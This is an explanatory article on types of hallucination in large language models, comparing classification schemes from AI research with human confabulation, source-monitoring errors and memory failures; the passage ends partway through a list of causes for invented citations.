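# Types of hallucination in large language models and their relation to human cognitive error

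## What hallucination, confabulation and memory error mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their output is usually fluent whether or not it is true, and "hallucination" is the common name for fluent output that is false or unsupported, such as an invented court case or a summary that says the opposite of the original article. Some researchers classify these errors by what the output contradicts, and others by where in the building or running of the model the fault arises. A third group repeats the question to see whether the error changes, and a fourth compares the errors with those of human memory and judgement. Some of their terms come from psychiatry and psychology, where they had older meanings.

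### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

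Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney", because the two names appear in similar sentences and people sometimes write the wrong one. If the software always takes the most likely token, it gives the right answer. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will sometimes pick "Sydney", and the model will then continue a text that already names Sydney as the capital. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely tokens. Neither way of choosing a token checks whether the sentence is true.

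The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The weights come to store many facts, known as parametric knowledge. This knowledge is patchy. The weights will probably store a fact repeated on thousands of pages but may not store the birthday of a minor official.

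A model can also draw on the prompt, the text that the user or the surrounding software supplies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error for each source. In the first, someone asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature without supplying a document, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of the winner, Jon Fosse. In the second, the prompt contains a news article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed a forecast of $2.3 billion, and the model writes a summary in which the company beat expectations. The two errors look alike, but a checker needs a list of prizewinners to catch the first and only the article to catch the second. The reference is whatever the checker compares the output with, and much of the disagreement about hallucination is about which reference to use.

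Developers then fine-tune the basic predictor, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the version that uses human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This can make the language model more likely to decline or to flag doubt, which training on ordinary web text does little to encourage. It can also have the opposite effect, because a rater who can't check a claim may prefer the confident version.

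Retrieval adds text to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Software searches a collection of documents and inserts the relevant passages before the model generates anything, so the model can answer from the supplied text instead of relying on stored facts. This helps, but the model can still depart from the passage. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no real capital, yet the output names a capital and adds a population of two million.

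### Hallucination and confabulation in the clinic

The French psychiatrist Esquirol brought the word hallucination into psychiatry in the nineteenth century. Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves (2015), in *Hallucinations and related concepts*, trace its history from there. For Esquirol, a person hallucinates when they are thoroughly convinced that they perceive something, but no external object has reached their senses. In an illusion, the person misperceives a real object. Under one later definition, a hallucination is an experience that occurs without an appropriate stimulus, has the full force of a real perception, and cannot be controlled at will. Psychiatrists have long disagreed about whether hallucinations come from a fault in the senses or in memory and imagination (Esquirol thought the latter), but on either view the patient seems to perceive something.

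In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) prefer "confabulation" for a text model's errors because the model perceives nothing. They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke.

In medicine, confabulation is the production of false memories without intent to deceive. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day. His doctors diagnosed Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine damages the brain and severely impairs memory. It was the early 2000s, but C said the year was 1976 and that he was 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited every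 week. Some of his claims had once been true. He claimed to have worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held thirty years earlier. His measured IQ was 90, not far below the 101 that his doctors estimated he had before the illness.

Questioning a confabulation can produce another one. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who correctly reports that he has four children but says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he answers that they are adopted, which is untrue. Henry is sincere throughout. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that patients like him feel strongly that they are right and resist correction.

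Clinicians disagree about what causes confabulation. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes two of the main hypotheses, that confabulations are true memories the patient has placed at the wrong time, and that they come from a faulty search through a damaged memory. Philosophers also disagree about the definition. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, points out that a confabulated statement might happen to be true, so falsehood can't be what makes it a confabulation. He argues that it is a confabulation because the apparent memory does not depend in the right way on any earlier representation of the event. By the same reasoning, a language model that produces a correct date by luck could still be confabulating.

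Kopelman finds that confabulation is most common in autobiographical memory, whereas the typical complaint about language models concerns general knowledge, which is a reason to compare the two carefully. On a standard set of questions, C scored 11 for confabulations about episodes in his own life, where healthy controls scored zero. On general knowledge he scored 2, and the controls averaged 5. An earlier patient, however, did exceed the controls on general knowledge.

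### Source monitoring, heuristics and biases

People without brain damage also misremember. A leading account of how this happens is the framework in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), which describes how people judge where a memory or belief came from, such as whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry on source monitoring that a memory usually carries no label naming its source, so people infer the source from the memory's features. Rich sights and sounds suggest a real event, while traces of mental effort suggest imagination. The judgement is usually quick, but sometimes it is slow and deliberate, as when a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then works out that Frank was out of town.

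The method sometimes fails because features overlap between sources. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", presumably because the word crossed their minds and they later mistook the thought for something they had heard. A basic tenet of the framework is that the same mechanisms produce both right and wrong attributions.

Errors of judgement are similar. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people estimate probabilities by heuristics, simple rules that generally work well but go wrong in predictable ways. They compared this to eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which is sensible but leads them to overestimate distances in haze. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of this kind, one that departs in a consistent direction from a norm of accuracy or rationality.

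The three heuristics in *Judgment under Uncertainty* are representativeness (judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class), availability (judging how common something is by how easily instances come to mind) and adjustment from an anchor (starting from a given number and moving away from it, in practice too little). For the first, the experimenters showed people short personality sketches of men from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants learned that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 and 70. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer are the prior odds multiplied by the weight of the evidence in the sketch. That weight is the same in both conditions, so the odds in the first should exceed the odds in the second by

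$$\frac{70/30}{30/70}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2\approx 5.44$$

The two groups gave essentially the same answers. With no sketch, people used the proportions correctly, but even an uninformative sketch moved their answers to about 50%. The experiment can show a bias because its answers can be measured against an exact norm. A single wrong answer, from a person or a model, does not show a bias.

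### Schacter's seven sins of memory

The Harvard psychologist Daniel Schacter proposed the best-known catalogue of memory errors in 1999 and has updated it since. *The seven sins of memory* (Schacter, 2021) divides the errors into sins of omission, in which a person fails to remember something, and sins of commission, in which a memory comes to mind but is wrong or unwanted.

| Sin | Kind | What happens | Everyday example |
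|---|---|---|---|
| Transience | Omission | A memory becomes harder to reach with time | Knowing what one ate yesterday but not a month ago |
| Absent-mindedness | Omission | Attention lapses at storage or when it is time to recall | Putting down the keys mid-conversation and losing them |
| Blocking | Omission | A stored memory will not come for the moment | An acquaintance's name on the tip of the tongue |
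| Misattribution | Commission | A memory or idea gets the wrong source | Remembering a dream as a real event |
| Suggestibility | Commission | Someone else's suggestion implants a memory | "Remembering" a childhood mishap that relatives made up |
| Bias | Commission | Present beliefs and feelings distort the past | Recalling a failed romance as unhappy from the start |
| Persistence | Commission | An unwanted memory keeps returning | Reliving a car crash for months |

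"Bias" here covers only distorted memories of the past, so it is narrower than cognitive bias in general. Fluent false output resembles errors of commission, so the comparison with models mostly concerns the lower half of the table.

Schacter also claims that the sins are by-products of useful processes in a system that works well. He had little experimental evidence when he first argued this, but there is more now, and he considers it particularly strong for misattribution. False memories of the "needle" kind can improve people's performance on later creative problems. People are also more likely to mix up the details of two overlapping episodes when they have correctly linked those episodes to draw an inference. These results support the claim that the process is useful, but not the stronger claim that each error is. Forgetting a baby in a hot car, one of Schacter's own examples of absent-mindedness,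 helps nobody, even if the automatic habits behind the lapse are useful to the same parent on other days.

### What a good classification must do

The human literature also contains both successful and failed classifications. A scheme should use one principle of division, but the treatment study above uses three. It lists four types of confabulation: slips in memory tests, false statements in conversation, fantastic stories with no basis in reality, and confabulations that the patient acts on. The first two depend on the setting, the third on content and the fourth on behaviour, so a fantastic story that the patient acts on fits two types.

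That also violates the next requirement, that categories should not overlap. Schacter admits some overlap in his own scheme, noting in *Memory Sins in Applied Settings* that memory failures linked to satellite navigation probably involve both transience and absent-mindedness. Categories should also cover every case. An "other" category formally meets this requirement but is of little use if many cases fall into it.

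Different people should also apply the scheme alike. Shaw and Porter reported in 2015 that 70% of their student participants had developed a false memory of committing a crime. As Schacter recounts, Wade and colleagues then re-scored the same reports, separating people who seemed to remember the crime from people who had merely come to believe in it, and the figure fell to between 25% and 30%. The data had not changed at all. Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

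$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. But if both put 90% of cases in the same category, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

Finally, a classification should support a prediction or a decision. The division of confabulations into spontaneous ones and those provoked by a question (also called momentary) does this fairly well. Kopelman reports that spontaneous confabulation is associated with frontal lobe damage and usually subsides between nine months and three years after onset, often leaving some provoked confabulation behind. A doctor who knows which kind a patient has can therefore predict something about its course. A scheme can meet every other criterion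 and still fail this one. For example, sorting model errors by the number of letters in the wrong word would be reliable but would not help anyone predict or decide anything.

### How the word entered AI research

The term "hallucination" is older in computing than most accounts suggest. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, traces it to 1982 and to John Tait, a doctoral student at Cambridge whose thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, described a program for summarising short texts. Tait used the phrase "the hallucination of matches" to criticise FRUMP, an earlier text-analysis system that tended to find what it was built to expect in a text, regardless of what the text said. He was bothered most that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty, and he thought it would probably have been better for it to produce no analysis.

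In image processing, the word had no such stigma. Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for generating clean fingerprint patterns from random input, and Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it around 2000 for adding plausible pixels to blurry faces. These programs were meant to hallucinate their entire output. Pearson thinks this is the more honest model for today's systems, because the same process produces both accurate and inaccurate output. This describes the mechanism fairly, but readers still need a word for the inaccurate output, such as a citation to a court case that doesn't exist.

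The modern technical use took hold in machine translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". They showed how to produce such failures on purpose, and early work concentrated on small changes to an input sentence that caused them. Hallucinations that arise without such changes are rare in translation. The source sentence determines most of what a translation can say, and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) suggests that hallucinations are rare because the task is more closed-ended than summarising or answering questions.

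Research on summarisation loosened the meaning of "hallucination". Some systems copy out the most important sentences and others paraphrase, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that those that paraphrase are more prone to hallucination. Researchers began to count any part of a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. They distinguished these extrinsic hallucinations from intrinsic ones, which contradict the document. In 2022, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* also applied the term to dialogue, question answering and the description of data tables.

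Chatbots, which came later, often answer without a source document. According to *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), "hallucination" in large language models often means a broader problem of factual accuracy, not tied to any particular task. The older senses are still used, and they can lead to opposite judgements of the same sentence. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who studies factual question answering might mark it correct.

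## Classifying by what the output contradicts

The two researchers who disagree about Holmes's address are checking the same sentence against different references. Most classifications of hallucination sort errors by the reference that the output contradicts. This is the dominant approach in computer science, and part of its appeal is that anyone who has the reference can check a label without knowing how the model works. The schemes differ over which references count. They also differ over how to classify a statement that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, which has proved the harder problem.

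### A source document as the reference

The oldest distinction still in use comes from summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source document. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented words or ideas from the document, and extrinsic if it added material that the document did not contain. In one of their test articles, Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because Khan and the office both appear in the article, but nothing there indicates that he had held it. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel does not appear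 in the article.

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* added contradiction to the distinction. It defines intrinsic hallucinations as output that contradicts the source and extrinsic ones as output that cannot be verified from the source. If an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, the addition is extrinsic. The description of Khan as a former mayor is classified differently under the two definitions. The article neither supports nor contradicts it, so it is intrinsic under the 2020 definition, which does not depend on contradiction, and extrinsic under the later one. Anyone comparing published rates of the two types needs to know which definition the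 annotators used.

Maynez and colleagues also measured how common the two types were. They took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries from four systems and one from the journalist who wrote the article, and gave every summary to three trained annotators. They counted a summary as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. By this measure, between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries were hallucinated, as were 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions, which often contained true facts that the article did not repeat, so a hallucination in this sense is not necessarily an error. Intrinsic hallucinations were less common in the journalists' summaries, appearing in 7% of them compared with 17% to 20% of the systems'.

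In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true. Even for the best system, over 90% of the hallucinations were wrong. One system correctly supplied the year of the London election, 2016, which was missing from the article. Maynez and colleagues argued that a hallucination like this is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary. The systems they tested date from 2020 or earlier. Current models store far more facts, so a larger share of what they add is probably true.

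The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* notes that researchers tolerate very little added material in summaries or descriptions of data tables, but more in open-ended conversation, where a system is also supposed to be engaging. Researchers still use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", which were coined for older systems. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) illustrates them with a context that says apples can be green, yellow or red. "The apples could only be blue" is intrinsic because it contradicts the context, while "All apples are delicious!" is extrinsic because the context doesn't mention taste. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, keeps both terms but divides extrinsic hallucinations into factual and non-factual ones, and counts invented proverbs as non-factual.

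### Adding the conversation and the world

A chatbot that answers a question from memory has no source document to contradict. Two surveys that first appeared in 2023 therefore added other things that an output can contradict. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of one of these surveys, distinguishes three types of hallucination. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a user asks for a summary of a paragraph about a friend called Hill and the model calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination departs from the model's own earlier output. In the survey's example, a model begins an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, by discussing Adam Silver and ends it by discussing his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination departs from established knowledge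 of the world. An example is the claim that the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was Urraca of Castile, when she was in fact Dulce of Barcelona.

This scheme uses "conflict" broadly, to cover unsupported claims as well as contradictions. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to in Japan. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned, and the researchers describe this as a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination. But the paragraphs don't say that it was a different temple, so the answer would be extrinsic under the 2022 survey's definitions. Zhang and colleagues likewise count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting. They say this gives them a clear and usable standard, but they admit that the choice is open to dispute. An idea for a research paper, for example, is unverifiable but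 may be sensible.

They do not count other kinds of bad answer as hallucinations. If a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "The capital of a European country", they class the reply as ambiguous because it is useless but true. They exclude incomplete answers and needless refusals for similar reasons. They say most recent research concerns the fact-conflicting type, and later benchmarks have adopted the category. *OnionEval* (2025), for example, tests smaller language models for it.

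The other survey, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), is now the usual source for the distinction between factuality and faithfulness. It defines a factuality hallucination as a departure from verifiable facts about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination as a departure from the user's input or an inconsistency within the output. Each has subtypes, and the examples below come from the survey.

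| Main type | Subtype | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction, wrong entity | The output names the wrong person or thing | Thomas Edison invented the telephone |
| Factuality | Contradiction, wrong relation | The output links real things in the wrong way | Edison invented the light bulb (he improved existing designs) |
| Factuality | Fabrication, unverifiable | No available source supports the claim | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" |
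| Factuality | Fabrication, overclaim | The output presents a contestable view as generally accepted | People widely recognise the tower as the start of green architecture |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The model does a different task | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, it answers the question in English |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The output contradicts the supplied text | The text puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, the summary in mountain ranges |
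| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The output contradicts itself | From 2*x* = 8 the model concludes that *x* = 3 |

As Brunello points out, the older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations does not cover whether a model followed its instructions, which is a large part of what people now want from one. This scheme does, but faithfulness has become a loose category, because an output can be unfaithful to the instruction, the supplied text or its own earlier steps. A single sentence can also fit more than one label. In one of Brunello's examples, the context gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the model answers that the tower is 1,083 metres tall. He classifies this as context inconsistency, but it is also a factual error. Evidence from annotation studies is needed to judge whether annotators can apply such labels consistently.

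### Training data as the reference

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that both surveys confuse hallucination with factuality. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. The hallucination is intrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. The paper treats whether the output is true of the world as a separate problem, with its own benchmarks and remedies.

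Factual errors and hallucinations do not always coincide. Suppose a user asks a model in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model's training data ends in September 2023. It answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. This is wrong because the Paris Games have happened since, but it is consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. Now suppose the prompt contains a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The clearest extrinsic case from Bang and colleagues is a question about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that they made up. If a model describes the shop's unique collection of novels, it has no basis for this in the prompt or its training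 data.

The training data could not have included information about the Paris Games, so answering "Tokyo" is a different sort of failure from describing an imaginary bookshop. That is a good reason for the narrower definition, but the definition also excludes some familiar falsehoods, because Bang and colleagues accept support from any part of the training data, however poor. Huang and colleagues trace the claim that Edison invented the light bulb to training text that repeats the misconception, and they call it a hallucination. Under the HalluLens definition, it would be only a factual error.

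Checking an output against training data is also hard, because the data runs to trillions of tokens and most developers do not publish it. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that nearly all advanced models have trained on it. Their first task generates 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, so that a model can't have memorised the test. The second asks for long answers and checks each claim in them against Wikipedia. They avoided a web search here because it would have tested the answers against current facts. The third asks about invented animals, medicines and products, and counts any information a model supplies about them as a hallucination.

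On the short questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 4% of the time and got 45% of its attempted answers wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, another model from 2024, declined 57% of the time and got 27% of its attempted answers wrong. Llama therefore hallucinated less often when it answered, but GPT-4o gave more correct answers overall (53% against 32%). These results do little to separate inconsistency with the training data from falsehood about the world, the distinction that motivated the benchmark, because a wrong answer about a stable Wikipedia fact is both. A test that separated them would need many cases like the Olympics question, where the training data do not match the world.

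### Inventories

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) keeps all of these distinctions in a list of fourteen types. The first four are the two pairs, intrinsic and extrinsic, and factuality and faithfulness. Four more (factual, contextual, instruction and logical errors) largely repeat the subtypes of Huang and colleagues. The remaining six are temporal errors, ethical violations, "amalgamated" hallucinations that wrongly merge several facts, nonsensical responses, errors in code, and mismatches between text and images.

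Cossio's list is a useful record of what people have complained about, but as a classification it fails the first requirement, which is to use one principle of division. Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations depend on the reference, ethical violations on the harm done, and code errors on the task, so the categories overlap. Cossio uses the same example for intrinsic and faithfulness hallucinations, a summary stating that regulators rejected a vaccine when, according to the article, they approved it. He lists a false accusation of misconduct against a professor, backed by an article that doesn't exist, as an ethical violation, but it is also a fabricated fact. He also classes the slip from Silver to Stern, which Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate a conflict with earlier output, as a nonsensical response. He acknowledges that the main taxonomies overlap and takes this as a sign that the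 field is still working out its categories.

### One definition with a variable reference

Liu and colleagues responded to this proliferation with a single definition of hallucination that requires whoever runs the evaluation to specify the reference. Their paper first circulated in December 2025 and was revised in June 2026.

The reference world model, *W*, is whatever counts as true for the task. Formally it is a triple

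$$W=(S,H,R)$$

where *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *H* is the set of possible histories of the interaction (instructions, dialogue, logs), and *R* is a set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history are admissible. Despite the name, *W* is not inside the language model. It can be a news article, a database, the rules of chess or a running computer program.

The view function, *V*, picks out the part of *W* that bears on a given input *x* and that the model can observe. The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source wins when sources disagree. Given *W* and *P*, a truth function *T* assigns one of three values to any single claim *c*:

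$$T_{W,P}(x,c)\in\{\text{true},\ \text{false},\ \text{unknown}\}$$

Finally, the evaluator breaks the output *y* down into the set of separate claims, *C*(*y*), that a user can observe in it. The output hallucinates with respect to *W* and *P* if and only if at least one of those claims is false:

$$\exists\, c\in C(y)\ \text{such that}\ T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

A single false claim makes an output a hallucination, so a long answer with one wrong date gets the same label as an answer that is wrong throughout. The condition does not include the view function, so a model can hallucinate about things outside its view. In the Nobel Prize example, the view is empty, but "Murakami" is still false according to the prize records.

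The question about Holmes's address shows what the conflict policy does. In this example, *W* contains both the passage about Baker Street and ordinary facts about the world. The table treats the two claims in the model's reply separately, and its columns differ only in the policy.

| | The passage overrides other knowledge | Facts about the world override the passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Holmes is a fictional character" | True, since the passage doesn't say otherwise | True |
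| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| Label for the reply | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

The labels swap if the model replies "221B Baker Street" instead. That reply is true under the first policy and false under the second, at least if one reads it as a claim about where a real person lives. Neither policy is wrong, since someone testing reading comprehension would want the first and someone building a general reference tool might want the second.

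The example also shows how much depends on how the output is split into claims. A careful reader could object that "no *real* address" doesn't contradict the passage, because the passage might be describing a fictional home. On that reading, the reply contains no false claim under either policy. Liu and colleagues admit that the evaluator chooses how to extract claims, and they say that extraction should preserve hedges, so that "X is likely true" does not become "X is true". Their definition excludes vague hedges like "X is likely true" but includes "X is 70% likely", because someone could show that the stated probability is wrong.

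The older schemes look like the same definition with its parts set differently. A false claim is an intrinsic hallucination if the source document is the only authority, and a factual error if the authority is the world. Setting *W* to the training data gives something close to the HalluLens definition.

### Errors in an agent's actions

Models increasingly work as agents, taking actions such as clicking buttons or running commands, observing the result and then acting again. The reference for an agent's output is the state of the environment, which changes as the agent acts. A fixed list of right answers is therefore inadequate. For example, "the agent can see the object" may be true only after the agent has opened a door.

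In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent is told to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The web page has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a command to click "submit-btn" and adds that it will now click the Submit button to complete the payment. *W* is the structure of the page, and the policy is that the page overrides the instruction. The agent has hallucinated because its command implies that a button called "submit-btn" exists, and the page has no such button.

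They separate this from planning errors, in which an agent understands the page correctly but chooses a bad course of action, and from failures to follow instructions, in which it understands the page but ignores the goal. By this standard, the model in the table above that answered a question instead of translating it did not hallucinate, since its answer was true. The distinction is sensible in principle, but an observer often sees only the action. Clicking a button that doesn't exist is fairly clear evidence of a false belief, but clicking "Cancel" could result from either a bad plan or a mistaken belief about what the button does.

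A companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), applies this definition in environments where software tracks every fact, so labelling needs no human judgement. The environments are small grid maps with rooms and objects, chess positions, and records of real command-line sessions. In some of the grid maps, notice-boards contradict what the agent has seen. The policy gives precedence to the agent's own observations, but the models tended to follow the notice-boards.

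On the grid maps, GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate of the fifteen model configurations tested, all from mid-2026 or earlier. It was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was directly in view but on 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what an action would lead to in a level with fire or flooding. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 3.7% and 20.1%. The benchmark counts all of these errors as hallucinations. Every fact in its world is fixed, so any wrong answer is a false claim about that world, but many people would call a wrong prediction about a fire a mistake in reasoning.

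Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's picture of the world is wrong. They set aside cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but training has pushed it to give a confident answer anyway. Yet their formal condition depends only on the output, so a false answer given in such a case still counts as a hallucination. They also grant that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information. It seems best to treat the formal condition as the definition and the talk of beliefs as a theory about what usually causes hallucination.

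### The case for the view, and its rivals

Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The number can't be compared with any other until someone specifies what the outputs were checked against, which is a good argument for sorting errors by reference. Once the reference is explicit, a second laboratory can repeat the check and either get the same labels or find out exactly where it disagrees. A model can become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate about facts at the same time if the two measurements use different references. Sorting errors this way requires neither access to the model's weights nor a theory of how the model works, whereas any classification by cause requires at least one of them.

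This advantage is smaller for open-ended questions, because no complete record of the world exists to check against. Liu and colleagues accept this and recommend a limited reference with a fixed version, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They concede that the evaluator is then judging consistency with that source, not absolute truth. A model that repeats an error in the source will therefore pass.

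Liu and colleagues also reply to three rival views. According to one, hallucination is mainly a problem of calibration, that is, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On this account, some errors are inevitable in initial training, and later training makes things worse by marking answers only as right or wrong, which gives no credit for "I don't know". Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining helps, but reply that it does not repair a faulty picture of the world. An agent whose picture of a web page is missing the Submit button can report that it is unsure what to do, but the form still doesn't get submitted. This is true, and it matters to anyone who wants the task done. But they also concede a good deal to the calibration view, because an agent that only reports its uncertainty has made no false claim and so hasn't hallucinated by their own definition.

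Some hallucinations would remain even with better retrieval, which others propose as the solution. In the paper's terms, retrieval changes *V* by showing the model more of the reference, so it works well for questions whose answers are in a document. It won't help when the model misreads the document, as in the Freedonia example, or when the answer has to be inferred. For example, searching for individual facts won't settle whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. This argument is convincing, and it would hold under almost any definition of hallucination.

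The last rival view is more practical. It holds that engineers don't need a single definition because they already have separate tools for summaries, factual questions and agents. Liu and colleagues answer that a common structure helps to predict which remedies will carry over from one setting to another. For example, retrieval should help with factual questions, where the reference consists of documents, but do little for running code, where the reference is the state of a program. They support this with examples, not an experiment. The results in *HalluWorld* could even support the rival view, since the same models did very well on some kinds of question and badly on others, and *HalluWorld* concludes that the failures are of distinct kinds. Engineers could want a shared vocabulary for reporting errors and still expect to need separate tools for fixing them.

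### True, unsupported and unverifiable claims

The oldest dispute in this part of the field is over statements that are true but have no support in the reference, like the year 2016 in the London summary. Six years later, researchers still write opposite rules for them. The instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) define a hallucination as a claim that the reference explicitly contradicts, and exclude correct details that the reference omits. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, generally counts any new factual information that annotators cannot verify from the image. They mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, and by that rule the label would apply even if the photographer was in Thailand. They do not mark "This is a street in Paris"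 if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

The first rule suits a test of whether answers are right, because a reference answer rarely includes everything true. The second suits a test of whether the model goes beyond its evidence, and it resembles Bernecker's argument that a confabulated memory may happen to be true. Hallucination rates measured under the two rules are not directly comparable, because each rule counts different things as hallucinations.

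The unified definition does not settle this dispute, and it creates another about claims that nobody can check. In the Freedonia example, the model says that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues label this claim "unknown" because no document gives a figure, and they do not count unknown claims as hallucinations. They still classify the whole output as a hallucination, but only because it also names a capital. Zhang and colleagues count all invented content that can't be checked as hallucination, and most users would probably agree, since such content is a large part of what people complain about.

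In their summarisation example, Liu and colleagues get around this problem by specifying that the article is a *complete* description of the events. If an evaluator takes this literally, anything the article leaves out did not happen, so every unsupported addition is false. The invented detail then counts as a hallucination, but so does the correct year in the London summary, because the article didn't give it. If the evaluator drops the assumption of completeness, the year no longer counts, but neither does any invention that the article fails to contradict. The statements affected by this choice are exactly the extrinsic hallucinations of the 2022 survey, so Liu and colleagues go too far in saying that their definition subsumes the earlier ones. The definition is still useful because it gives evaluators a place to record which option they chose.

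The other main objection is that a conflict with the reference does not show how the error arose. When a model names Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate, the correct name may never have been in its training data. The weights may also store the name, but random sampling picked a less likely token. Or fine-tuning may have trained the model to offer a famous name instead of declining to answer. Liu and colleagues' definition gives the answer the same label in all three cases, though they regard the study of mechanisms as complementary to their own work.

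## Classifying by where the failure arises

Other researchers would count the three ways of arriving at "Murakami" as different types of error. They would define each type by its cause, because two errors that look identical may need different fixes.

An invented citation is a good example. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a paper showing that chloroquine cures COVID-19. It supplies an author, a title, a journal and a year, all of which look plausible, but no such paper exists. The reference could have come about in at least four ways:

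1. The training data contained no paper that fitted the request, so the model combined a likely surname with a likely title and journal.
2. The training data contained the false reference. Someone had made it up or garbled it on a web page, and the model reproduced it.
3. The weights store the details of a real paper on chloroquine, but the model failed to retrieve them and produced something similar.
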